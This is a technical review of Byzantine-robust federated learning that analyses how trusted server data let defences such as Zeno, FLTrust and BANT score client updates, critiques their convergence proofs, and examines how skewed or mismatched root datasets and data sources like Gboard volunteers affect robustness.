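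A compromise between the two groups doesn't help. If five clients report +1 and five report −1, an answer of 0 is off by 1 whichever group is honest. If the malicious group reports −99 instead, the midpoint is off by 50, and the attacker can make this error as large as it likes. Past updates don't help either, because each group can stay consistent throughout training. Four malicious clients out of ten cannot create this ambiguity, because they are too few to imitate the six honest ones. If only one client in ten is honest, the malicious clients can form nine rival groups, each as large as the honest one.

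In the digit example, one correctly labelled image is enough, because a server that knows the image shows a 3 can see which group's model classifies it correctly.

### What a few trusted examples add

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, turned this idea into a general model called semi-verified learning. The learner has a large untrusted dataset, of which a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest and the rest may be anything. It also has a few points verified to come from that distribution. It can then work in two stages.

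1. Using only the untrusted data, it produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is possible because bad data that resemble the good data can shift an answer only slightly, while bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which gets its own candidate.
2. It uses the verified points to choose from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points proportional to log m, so 1,000 candidates need only about ten times as many points as two.

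For example, suppose an unknown average is either +1 or −1, and individual data points scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single verified point falls on the wrong side of zero 16 per cent of the time. The average of four does so 2.3 per cent of the time, and the average of nine about 0.1 per cent.

The number of parameters hardly matters at the second stage, because the learner compares two candidates only along the line that joins them, checking which one the verified points are closer to. Estimating 100,000 parameters from verified points alone is far harder, because every parameter adds its own error. This fits the earlier finding that 100 images are too few to train a good MNIST model but enough to weigh the clients' updates.

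Verified points also help only to a limited extent. Charikar and colleagues observe that a learner without verified points could draw random groups of k points from the untrusted data. If a fraction α of the data are good, about (1/α)^k draws would probably produce one group made up entirely of good points. So if a tenth of the data are good, three verified points can do no more than pick the best of about 1,000 candidates.

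The early results were imprecise. When only a fraction α of the data is good, at most half, the method of Charikar and colleagues estimates an average with an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the good data. With a tenth of the data good, the error is about 3σ, however much untrusted data the learner has. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data with a bell-shaped distribution, a longer list of candidate estimates can reduce the error to any chosen ε. The number of verified points needed grows in proportion to log²(1/α)/ε⁴ and does not depend on the number of parameters. With a quarter of the data good and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 19,000 points, ignoring constant factors. Averaging only verified points would take about 10 million of them for a model with 100,000 parameters.

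The theorem, however, requires an amount of untrusted data that grows like the number of parameters raised to a power proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. In the same example that logarithm is about 190, so no real dataset would be large enough. The result shows what a little trusted data can achieve in principle, but it is not a practical method for a server with 100 clients.

The same approach works for some classification tasks. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can find an accurate threshold rule using labels bought from crowd workers, even when most of the workers are malicious and the rest make random mistakes.

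Zeno, FLTrust and similar methods skip the list and score each update directly against the root dataset. They keep the central assumption of semi-verified learning, that trusted data and honest data come from the same or nearly the same distribution.

### What a convergence theorem measures

The loss averaged over all the clients' data, F, has zero gradient at a minimum, so most of the theorems bound the squared length of its gradient, ‖∇F‖², averaged over T rounds of training. A useful bound shrinks as T grows. Any part that doesn't shrink is an error floor, the error that attackers or poor server data may cause however long training lasts.

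All four theorems below assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that when the model moves some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. They differ in their other assumptions.

| Method | Shape of the loss | Assumption about the server's data | Published error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | Any smooth loss | On average, the loss on the server's batch equals F | Depends on the noise in honest gradients and on b |
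| Zeno++ | Any smooth loss | The server's gradient differs from that of F by a bounded amount, V₃ | A multiple of k²V₁ + V₃ + ε |
| FLTrust | Strongly convex | Same distribution as the clients' data | 12αΔ₁/ρ |
| BANT | Convex | Similar to the clients' data, up to δ₁ | 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N) |

### Zeno: the server's batch picks the winner

The theorem for Zeno, by Xie and colleagues, assumes that honest gradients have a variance of at most V and a mean squared length of at most G. With m clients, q of them malicious, and a server that drops b ≥ q updates, the error floor is

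2(b − q + 1)(m − q)V / (m − b)².

With 20 clients, 8 of them malicious, the floor is V/6 if the server drops exactly 8 updates and 1.9V if it drops 12. Overestimating the number of attackers by four therefore makes the floor about 11 times as high.

A second version of the theorem applies when each client holds different data. It still requires the server's loss to match F on average, so the server must be able to sample from every client's data. The floor includes the term 4bG/m. Since ‖∇F‖² never exceeds G, the bound guarantees nothing once the server drops a quarter of the clients. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on such data with up to 12 malicious clients out of 20, which is far outside the range where the theorem provides a useful guarantee.

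Molodtsov and colleagues object to a step that both versions share. For a model fixed in advance, the loss on a random batch equals F on average. But the server keeps the updates that did best on this batch, so the new model depends on the batch, and its loss on that batch tends to be lower than its true loss.

The proof in the appendix confirms the objection. Xie and colleagues sort the updates by score, then treat the sorted updates as fixed while averaging over the server's possible batches. The unsorted updates are independent of the batch because the server draws it after they arrive, but their order depends on the batch because the server uses it to sort them.

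The mistake is serious, because the conclusion fails in a small example that satisfies all the assumptions. Let the model be a single number x, and let each data point z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss is ½(x − z)², so the best model is x = 0. Two of the three clients are malicious. The server draws one data point per round and, with b = 2, keeps only the best update.

In every round, one malicious client sends the update that would move the model to exactly +1, and the other sends the update that would move it to exactly −1. If the server draws +1, the first update brings the loss on its batch to zero, and the honest client cannot beat that. If the server draws −1, the second update wins. The model jumps at random between +1 and −1 for ever, and ‖∇F‖² is 1 at both points. If the honest client averages 100 data points, V is 0.01, and according to the theorem the long-run average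 of ‖∇F‖² is at most 0.02. (The size penalty doesn't prevent the attack, since for a convex loss the theorem allows it to be arbitrarily small.)

Xie and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the server's batch size does not affect the convergence rate, so one data point is enough in theory. That conclusion depends on the faulty step. In the example, a batch of 100 points would keep the model within roughly 0.1 of zero, because the batch's average would rarely be much further from zero than that.

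### Zeno++: a condition that cancels the guarantee

For Zeno++, Xie and colleagues proved a bound that needs no limit on the number of malicious clients or on how stale their updates are. After T accepted updates, the average of ‖∇F‖² is at most

[F(x₀) − F(x*)] / (α√γ T) + (√γ/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε),

where x₀ is the starting model, x* is the best one and γ is the step size. The error floor, the second part, has three ingredients:

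- k²V₁ is the cost of an outdated server gradient. The server refreshes its gradient at least every k updates, and V₁ is the largest squared length any gradient of F or of the server's loss can have.
- V₃ is the average squared distance between the server's gradient and the gradient of F. It includes both the random error of a small batch and any lasting difference between the server's data and the clients'. Larger batches reduce only the random error.
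- ε is the tolerance in the acceptance test.

The constant α links the bound to the acceptance test in a way that undoes the guarantee. The theorem requires the test's ρ to be at least α√γ V₁/V₂, where V₂ is the smallest squared length the server's gradient can have. But if ρ is much larger than γ, the test rejects everything, even a gradient that points in the same direction as the server's. So α must shrink in proportion to √γ, and the factor √γ/α in front of the error floor cannot become small.

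With the settings from the CIFAR-10 experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and k = 10), the factor is at least 50 and k² is 100, so the floor is at least 5,000V₁ times a constant that the theorem leaves unstated. By assumption, ‖∇F‖² is already at most V₁. Xie and colleagues also state that with a step size of 1/(LT) the bound falls like 1/(α√T), but α would also have to fall like 1/√T, so the bound doesn't fall at all.

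### FLTrust: a bound that grows every round

Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least μ in every direction. Neural networks don't have such losses. The clients' data and the root dataset must all come from one distribution, and each client takes a single training step per round. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that identical distributions are an odd assumption for federated learning, and the experiments with FLTrust mostly used uneven data. For any number of malicious clients, the published bound on the distance between the model after t rounds and the best model is

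‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ,

with 1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL.

Here α is the step size, and ρ has nothing to do with the penalty in Zeno. Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the reference update may be from the true gradient because the root dataset is small. The formula for the first is

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ)),

where |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and σ₁ is roughly how much the gradient of one example varies in any single direction. For 100 root examples, 100,000 parameters and δ = 0.05, Δ₁ is about 60σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take about 358,000 root examples, or six times the whole MNIST training set. FLTrust needed only 100 in practice, so the theorem cannot be the explanation for its success.

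A larger root dataset would not make the bound useful, because the first term never shrinks from round to round. The proof sets the step size to α = μ/(2L²), so 2αL equals μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, then 1 − ρ is 0.9987 + 0.1, or about 1.099, even before adding the term with Δ₂. After 100 rounds, the bound is more than 12,000 times the distance at the start of training.

The same happens for every possible μ and L. The square root is less than 1 by at most μ²/(4L²), and the proof then adds μ/L, which is always larger because μ cannot exceed L. Other step sizes don't help, because for a general α the proof gives a factor of √(1 − αμ + α²L²) + 2αL, which is above 1 for every positive α. Cao and colleagues say that their final error estimate holds only if |1 − ρ| < 1, but no step size satisfies that condition.

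The trouble starts with the proof's first lemma, which limits how far the combined update g can be from the true gradient:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖.

Even if the reference g₀ is perfect, the lemma only limits the error to twice the length of the gradient, which is the error of a full step in exactly the wrong direction. FLTrust would never take such a step with a perfect reference, because it gives zero weight to updates whose cosine similarity with the reference is negative, but the lemma is too loose to rule it out.

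A tighter lemma could not prove that the guarantee holds however many clients are malicious. In the earlier example, the model starts at (3, 4), the loss is ½‖w‖² and the step size is 0.1. Suppose every client is malicious and sends an update at just under 90 degrees to the reference. The trust scores are all tiny but positive, and only their ratios matter, so the server takes a full-length step sideways. After 100 rounds, the model's distance from the minimum has grown from 5 to 8.2, and the loss has risen from 12.5 to almost 34. A valid theorem would have to assume that honest clients hold some minimum share of the total trust, but the published proof never uses the honest clients' updates.

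### BANT: what a sound proof costs

Molodtsov and colleagues avoid the mistake in Zeno's proof by keeping the server's N examples fixed and bounding the error they cause for all possible models at once. It then doesn't matter that the model depends on those examples. If G of the n clients are honest, their bound on the average of ‖∇F‖² is

[f̂(x₀) − f̂(x̂*)] / (γT) · 4n/(βG) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N).

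Here f̂ is the loss on the server's examples, x̂* is the model that minimises it, β is the share of each client's weight that the server renews every round, and σ² is the variance of honest gradients. The first term shrinks with training, but more slowly when few clients are honest. With ten clients and β = 0.5, the factor 4n/(βG) is 8 if all are honest and 80 if only one is. Smaller steps reduce the second term, and the last two terms make up the floor.

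The term ζ(N) is the error from judging updates on a finite sample of N examples, and Molodtsov and colleagues give it as order 1/N. That rate leaves out a large multiplier. Their proof bounds the error of the worst single parameter and then multiplies by the number of parameters, d. Making the bound hold for all possible models at once appears to introduce a second factor of d. ResNet-18, the network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and the server had 500 examples, so d/N alone is about 22,000. BANT worked with 100 examples, which the theorem, like FLTrust's, is far too pessimistic to explain.

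The theorem also requires the server's loss to be convex. The version for AutoBANT drops this requirement, but assumes that the server finds weights whose loss is within some δ of the best possible, and adds 4δ/γ to the bound. Longer training requires smaller steps, which make this term larger unless the server searches more precisely. The server searches by mirror descent, whose standard guarantee holds only for convex problems, so the theory does not ensure that the search will succeed with a neural network.

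The other part of the floor, 3δ₁, comes from differences between clients. The theorem assumes that the squared distance between any honest client's gradient and the gradient of F is at most δ₁ + δ₂‖∇F‖², with δ₂ no larger than 1/12. The server counts as one of these honest clients, so δ₁ also covers differences between its data and everyone else's. The coefficient should probably be larger than 3. Dividing the last line of the proof by the factor in front of ‖∇F‖² gives 2(3 + 3Lγ), which is about 6.5 at the largest step size the theorem allows. With that coefficient, the theorem stops guaranteeing progress once the gradient of F has shrunk to about 2.5 times the typical gap between one client's gradient and the average.

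Molodtsov and colleagues call a term of this kind unavoidable when some clients are malicious, and the two-worlds argument suggests why. A malicious client can differ from the average as much as honest clients can and pass for an honest one with unusual data. A root dataset can expose it only if the server's data differ from the average by less than that.

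## What happens when the server's data do not resemble the clients' data?

The methods described so far rely on a root dataset that resembles the clients' data. Their theorems either assume this resemblance or include a mismatch error term that training cannot remove. A real server's data can differ from the clients' in three ways, with different consequences.

The server's class mix can differ from the clients'. A server that collects handwritten digits might have 80 ones and two or three of every other digit. The inputs can also look different, for example when the server tests updates on heart recordings from one country's patients and the clients are hospitals in another. An honest client can also have data unlike anyone else's, including the server's. If a single clinic treats a rare disease, a root dataset of 100 examples will almost certainly contain no case of it.

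Most experiments concern the class mix, because it is the easiest to simulate.

### Ten classes, ten directions

A simple example shows how a skewed class mix in the root dataset affects the scores. Suppose there are ten classes, and the examples of each class pull the model with equal strength in a direction at right angles to the other nine. A client that holds only class k then sends an update of length 1 in that class's direction. If a fraction pₖ of the root dataset belongs to each class k, the server's reference update is p = (p₁, …, p₁₀), and its cosine with that client's update is pₖ/‖p‖.

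If the root dataset has ten examples of each class, every pₖ is 0.1 and ‖p‖ is 0.32, so all ten single-class clients have a cosine of 0.32. That is far from 1, but the clients get equal weight because FLTrust's weights depend only on the ratios between trust scores. If 80 per cent of the root dataset comes from class 1 and the rest is spread evenly, a class-1 client has a cosine of 0.997 and a class-5 client 0.028. The class-5 client then gets 1/36 of the class-1 client's weight, although it is just as honest.

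| Share of root data from class 1 | Cosine of a class-1 client | Cosine of a class-5 client | Honest class-5 clients that one attacker cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.07 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 0.997 | 0.028 | 17.5 |

The last column concerns an attacker who wants the model to forget class 5. Its update points half towards class 1 and half away from class 5. With a balanced root dataset, the two halves cancel in the cosine and the update gets no weight. With a skewed one, the class-1 half makes the cosine positive, so the update gets weight and its other half harms the model's accuracy on class 5. At a share of 80 per cent, the update has a trust score of 0.69, and it takes 17.5 honest class-5 clients to undo its effect on class 5.

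The clients cannot correct the skew in this model. When each class has one client, FLTrust's weights are exactly p₁ to p₁₀, so the combined update points in the same direction as the reference. Although the clients have many more examples of each class than the server, the server's class proportions determine how much each class counts.

Scores based on the loss have the same weakness. A short step lowers the server's loss by about γ⟨v, g⟩, which is γpₖ for a client that holds only class k. BANT would therefore also give the clients shares equal to p₁ to p₁₀, and Zeno would first drop the clients whose classes are rare in the server's data.

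### Where real networks depart from the model

In a neural network, the updates from different classes are not orthogonal. Training on an image of a 1 raises the network's output for "one" and lowers its outputs for the other nine digits, so the last-layer updates of single-class clients partly oppose each other. A class-5 client could then have a negative cosine and a weight of zero. In the earlier layers, the classes share features such as edges and strokes, so their updates are more similar.

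The strength of each pull also changes during training. Once the network recognises ones reliably, those images produce small gradients. If the pull of class 1 falls to a tenth of the others, a root dataset with 80 per cent ones favours class-1 clients by a factor of 3.6 instead of 36. This bias should shrink most on easy tasks, where the network soon learns the common class.

A small batch may contain no examples of a rare class. If 80 of the 100 root examples are ones, only two or three are fives. If there are two, a random batch of 32 contains neither in about 46 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds the server has no evidence about class 5.

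Most clients also hold more than one class. Every client with an equal mix of all ten has a cosine of 0.39 with the 80 per cent reference, so these clients all get the same weight. Their updates carry information about the nine rare classes into the model along with class 1.

### Skewing the class mix on purpose

Cao and colleagues tested this with FLTrust. They drew a chosen fraction of the 100 root examples from class 1, which they called the bias probability, and the rest evenly from the other classes. For a dataset with ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a balanced sample. The table shows FLTrust's error rates with 20 per cent malicious clients. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the error under the worst of the four untargeted attacks.

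| Dataset | Balanced | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, uneven | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
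| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

FLTrust works nearly as well at biases up to 0.4 as it does with balanced data. The largest increase in error is on CIFAR-10, where the adapted attack raises it from 0.20 to 0.27. At 0.6, an attack ruins the model on three of the six datasets and severely damages it on CIFAR-10. At 0.8, it ruins the model on all six.

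Without an attack, a bias of 0.8 barely raises the error on five of the six datasets, so whoever runs the server would see a model training normally and have no warning that the defence had stopped working. A possible reason, based on the ten-class model, is that a skewed reference still points in a broadly useful direction but gives an attacker a way to get a harmful update trusted. The exception is CIFAR-10, the hardest of the ten-class tasks, where a bias of 0.8 ruins the model even when every client is honest. Plain averaging had an error of 0.16 on CIFAR-10, so the defence itself caused the failure.

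The effect of the skew also depends on the attack. On MNIST with IID clients, the attack designed for Krum gave an error of 0.07 at a bias of 0.4 and 0.89 at 0.6, while the attack designed for the trimmed mean gave only 0.12 at 0.6. The skew barely helped the scaled backdoor, whose success rate never exceeded 0.06 at biases up to 0.8. This is probably because the backdoor relies on very long updates, which FLTrust rescales regardless of the class mix.

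One result contradicts the ten-class model. At a bias of 0.6, the attack designed for Krum did far more harm when the clients' data were IID (0.89) than when they were uneven (0.12). In the model, clients have an average cosine of 0.31 with the skewed reference when their data are uneven and 0.51 when they are IID, so the attack should have done less harm when the data were IID. Cao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

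At a bias of 1.0, the server's data contain only the digit 1. Without an attack, the error was lower with IID clients (0.34) than with uneven clients (0.80), as the model predicts, because every IID client's update still reflected all ten digits.

In 2026, Mouri and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Purchase dataset, which has 100 classes of customer, using their own attack and making 20 per cent of the clients malicious.

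| Bias probability | Accuracy, no attack | Points lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 0.9 | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

The decline is gradual, which is surprising because these root datasets were more skewed than the bias values might suggest. With 100 classes, a balanced sample would have a bias of 0.01, so even the starting point over-represents one class tenfold. At a bias of 0.9, only ten of the 100 root examples are left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes are missing. The model still reached 60 per cent accuracy, probably because the clients' data were IID and each client's update again reflected the missing classes. Mouri and colleagues call FLTrust highly sensitive to the class mix but still recommend it wherever a server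 can collect a small trusted dataset.

In both sets of experiments, the root examples came from the same benchmark as the clients' data, so the images had the same source, format and labelling rules. These tests measure only the effect of the class mix. Data that a server collects itself would usually differ in other ways too.

### When the inputs look different

Suppose that in the ten-class model the clients' data come from a different camera or population, so that their examples of each class push the model in a direction 60 degrees from the server's examples of that class. This halves every honest client's cosine, from 0.32 to 0.16 with a balanced root dataset. FLTrust's weights do not change, because all the honest scores shrink by the same factor. Zeno++ would be more likely to reject honest updates, because its threshold is fixed.

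The shift does help an attacker who can imitate the server's data. An update that points in exactly the same direction as the reference has a cosine of 1 whatever the clients' data look like. It would get 3.2 times an honest client's weight without the shift and 6.3 times with it.

The experiment on heart recordings by Molodtsov and colleagues had a real mismatch of this kind. The server scored the five hospitals' updates on recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection. Both sets of recordings had 12 leads and the same sampling rate, but they came from different patients and hospitals.

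BANT coped well with the shift. Without an attack it almost matched undefended training, so the shift can have done little harm, and its G-mean held up under every attack. Its F1 score, which also falls when many of the alarms are false, was less steady, dropping from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 when four of the five clients used inner product manipulation.

On the same recordings, FLTrust's G-mean was 0.95 both without an attack and with flipped labels, but it fell to 0.62 with random gradients, 0.06 under inner product manipulation and 0.02 under "A Little Is Enough". The difference between the server's recordings and the hospitals' is probably not the main reason for the three low scores, because FLTrust failed under the same three attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Molodtsov and colleagues, where the server's images came from the same dataset as the clients'.

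Another score based on the loss comes from Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*. In their method, Grad-BANT, clients send compressed updates, and the server estimates the fall in loss from the gradients without measuring it. Leaving out the compression, the score of an update g is

⟨v, g⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖g‖²,

where v is the server's gradient, γ the step size and L the smoothness of the server's loss. The server turns these scores into weights as BANT does.

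In the ten-class model, the penalty for length further disadvantages rare classes because it is the same for every update of length 1. If Lγ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.025, and a class that makes up 2.2 per cent of the root dataset gets nothing.

The theory of Shestakov and colleagues also requires the squared distance between the server's gradient and the honest clients' average gradient to be at most η₀ + η₁‖∇f‖², with η₁ below 1. The η₀ term adds a permanent error. With η₀ = 0, the ten-class model meets this condition only when the bias is below 0.4. FLTrust's robustness also began to decline at about that level, though this may be a coincidence, because the theorem concerns a different method.

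### Honest clients who resemble nobody

An honest client can have data unlike the server's or any other client's. If all its data belong to a class for which the server has no examples, its update in the ten-class model points in an eleventh direction. Its cosine with the reference is zero, so FLTrust gives it no weight in any round, and the model never learns from its data. If half of its data are fives and half belong to the unknown class, its cosine is 0.22. It then gets about 70 per cent of the weight of a client with only fives, and the model learns the unknown class along with the fives. The model is therefore more likely to learn about a new disease from a hospital with a few cases among many ordinary patients than from a clinic that treats nothing else.

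Average accuracy does not show this kind of loss. In the experiments with uneven MNIST data, a bias of 0.8 raised FLTrust's error without an attack from 0.05 to 0.11. This could mean that the model became slightly worse on every digit, or that it began misclassifying more than half the images of one digit and did no worse on the others, which would be much worse for people who write that digit. Cao and colleagues report only the overall error, so their results do not show which happened.

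Of FLTrust's experiments, the one on human activity recognition (HAR) comes closest to a test with naturally different clients, because each client is a real person. FLTrust did almost as well there as plain averaging. However, the server's root dataset of 100 examples came from the pooled data of the same 30 people, about three from each, so the experiment does not show what happens to a person whose way of walking is missing from the root dataset.

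Clients differed more in the wildlife experiment in *FoggyTrust*. Thirty clients held camera-trap photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, ten clients in each, and the model had to recognise 151 categories. Plain averaging was the most accurate method without an attack, under flipped labels, and under the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Scoring the updates therefore reduced accuracy more than these two attacks did. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so the result may partly reflect slower learning under the defences, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

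Methods that make a yes-or-no decision about each client are harder on clients with unusual data. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that existing detectors often label honest clients as malicious, and that a server cannot know how its clients' data are distributed. In their method, the server generates synthetic data and scores clients on them. Yet one of their two rules also flags many honest clients, because it accepts only clients whose loss is below the median. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it flags about 50, so at least 30 honest clients are flagged even if it catches every attacker. Honest clients with unusual data are likely to be among them because their losses are likely to be high.

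No score computed from the server's examples can fully make up for a mismatch between its data and the clients' data. Suppose an honest update and a malicious one point in the same direction, one that the server's data don't represent. Both have the same cosine and the same effect on the server's loss, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the server to balance the classes in its own data. Its examples are labelled, so it can draw each batch with equal numbers from every class. In the ten-class model, this restores equal weights even if 80 per cent of the examples are images of the digit 1. But the server would be relying on two or three images for each of the other digits, and it cannot draw examples of a class it doesn't have. Equal numbers are also wrong if some classes are much rarer among the clients, and the server cannot measure how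 rare they are.

A second approach keeps updates that disagree with the reference and turns them towards it. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) criticises FLTrust's trust score for shrinking updates without correcting their direction, and for discarding updates with a negative cosine along with anything useful in them. In the paper's tests, correcting the direction consistently gave better accuracy than FLTrust's score across several datasets. On CIFAR-100, with 5 per cent of the 3,000 root images corrupted with noise, its accuracy was comparable to FLTrust's with clean root data. However, FLTrust normally uses only 100 root images.

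Suppose the server in the ten-class example moves each update halfway towards the 80 per cent reference. An honest class-5 update then keeps half of its pull towards class 5, whereas FLTrust would have given it almost no weight. But an attacker's update that points directly away from class 5 also keeps half of its pull. The two updates are at 88 and 92 degrees to the reference, so a correction based on the angle treats them almost identically. To prevail, the honest class-5 clients would have to outnumber the attackers who target their class.

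*FoggyTrust* instead gives each group of similar clients its own root dataset, which matches the group's data. A regional server runs FLTrust within each group, and a central server averages the groups' updates. In the standard uneven split, half of each client's images belong to one class. In the ten-class model, such a client has a cosine of 0.60 with a balanced reference and 1 with a reference that has the same class mix. With the matching reference, honest clients keep the same weights relative to each other, but a malicious client gets less weight relative to them.

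On CIFAR-10, this improved on FLTrust's accuracy by more than 50 per cent under the attacks designed for Krum and the trimmed mean. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the differences were small, and each method did better in some of the tests. On the wildlife photographs, using a root dataset for each habitat narrowed the gap to plain averaging but did not close it, so a mismatch between the server's data and the habitats cannot be the only reason scoring did worse there.

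The comparison also favours *FoggyTrust* because each of its ten groups had its own 100 root examples, 1,000 in all, while FLTrust had 100. When 100 examples were split evenly among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 0.963 to 0.788. The method also requires knowing which group each client belongs to. In the image experiments, the experimenters grouped clients by the class they had assigned to each, which a real server could not see. Grouping by location is more realistic, but it works only if clients in the same place have similar data. The central server does not score the groups, so an attacker who took over one group entirely would control its share of the average.

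Another option is to choose the weights jointly, as AutoBANT does. A class-5 update may do little for the server's loss by itself but improve a combination that lacks fives. However, AutoBANT tends to give attackers small weights instead of zero. Molodtsov and colleagues say this contributes to unstable training, a drawback that BANT lacks. AutoBANT also needs more server data than BANT, and it can use an update only if the server has some examples on which that update helps.

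## Where can a server get clean data without collecting it from clients?

All these remedies need the server to hold some data, yet people use federated learning because the data cannot go to a server. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a description of Google's system, lists three situations that suit federated learning: the data on the devices are more relevant than the data on servers, they are private, or they are impractical to send. How the server can get a root dataset depends on the situation. If the data are only too bulky to send, the server can collect a hundred examples. If they are private, it needs examples from people who agree to share theirs, or examples made for the purpose. If the devices' data are more relevant, the server already has data, but of the wrong kind.

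### Is the assumption realistic?

Cao and colleagues think a server can collect clean data cheaply, because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples. A company that wants to recognise digits can pay people to label some. They say Google has its own employees type on Gboard to get data for next-word prediction.

In their 2025 paper on existing aggregation rules, Fang and colleagues call the assumption that the server holds clean data often impractical, for the distribution and privacy reasons given earlier. Minghong Fang was also joint first author of FLTrust, which relies on that assumption. Their own method uses only the clients' updates, but its convergence proof assumes that the server computes its extra updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. They say this is for the analysis only, but it means that the theorem covers a different method from the one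 they tested.

The privacy objection applies only to some sources. Employees who type sentences for the purpose reveal nothing that they want to hide.

The objection that the server's data may be distributed differently from the clients' data is harder to answer. FLTrust tolerated a moderately skewed class mix, but a server needs to know that its own skew is moderate. Severe skew often had little visible effect until an attack. According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), the developers of Gboard's query suggestions never had access to the training data, so they could not inspect it to compare it with other data. A server can still ask clients for summary statistics, but malicious clients can falsify those too.

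### Google's keyboard

Cao and colleagues cite a blog post by McMahan and Ramage (2017), *Federated Learning*, for the example of Google's employees, but the post mentions neither employees nor a root dataset. It is about query suggestions, not next-word prediction, and it tells developers to expect to build and evaluate models without direct access to raw data. Google may have used its employees' typing elsewhere, but the post is not evidence of that.

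*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes 7.5 billion sentences that Google held on its servers. They came from users in the United States who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. Google removed identifying information and cut the snippets to a few words. The researchers compared the sources of this text with the sources of the text on users' phones.

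| Type of app | Text on Google's servers | Text on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 66% |
| Web input | 35% | 5% |
| Long-form text | 5% | – |
| Social media | – | 16% |
| Other | – | 12% |

Web input's share was seven times as large on the servers as on the phones, and social media did not appear as a category on the servers. This is probably because the server text came only from Google's own apps.

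The researchers then trained the same network twice, once on the server text and once by federated learning on phones, and measured how often its first suggestion was the word the user typed. On the server text the two models scored almost the same, 16.5 and 16.4 per cent. On the phones the federated model scored 15.8 per cent and the server-trained model 15.0, a gap only as large as their margins of error combined (0.3 and 0.5 points). A server that relied on its own text would have missed this advantage. That matters less for a defence, which has to recognise harmful updates rather than rank two good ones.

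A root dataset of 100 examples is too small for a language model, however. Sentences in the server text averaged 4.1 words, so 100 of them contain about 410 words and would miss at least 96 per cent of the model's 10,000-word vocabulary. Even 400 sentences, about as many as an average phone trained on, would miss most of it. Volunteers can supply far more text than this, but employees typing by hand would struggle, especially since Gboard supports more than 600 language varieties and each would need its own set.

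Gboard is not an example of scoring. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google's service does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them before combining them.

### Public data, volunteers and third parties

Public datasets are the easiest source. The server in the experiment on heart recordings used one, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how Google trained Gboard's language models on public data before the federated stage. The usual weakness is that public data doesn't match the clients' data. For example, public text often differs from what a keyboard's users type. An attacker can also download the same data. It would still have to guess which batch the server draws in each round, but it could see which classes have few examples and target those.

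Xie and colleagues suggest two other sources for Zeno++. The first is a group of trusted clients that upload some of their data, with noise added to protect privacy. Google already collects speech from volunteers, without adding noise. According to its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, users can donate snippets of dictation, normally up to 15 seconds long. Google keeps the snippets for at most 18 months, and human reviewers may hear them.

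The volunteers must be trusted, because attackers can volunteer too. Suppose a keyboard app has a million users, 10,000 of them malicious, and 1 per cent of the honest users agree to share data. If every malicious user volunteers, the server receives data from 9,900 honest people and 10,000 attackers, so attackers make up about half of the contributors to the root dataset despite being only 1 per cent of users. The server therefore has to choose the volunteers itself or know who they are, which is feasible for a group of hospitals but not for a keyboard app open to everyone.

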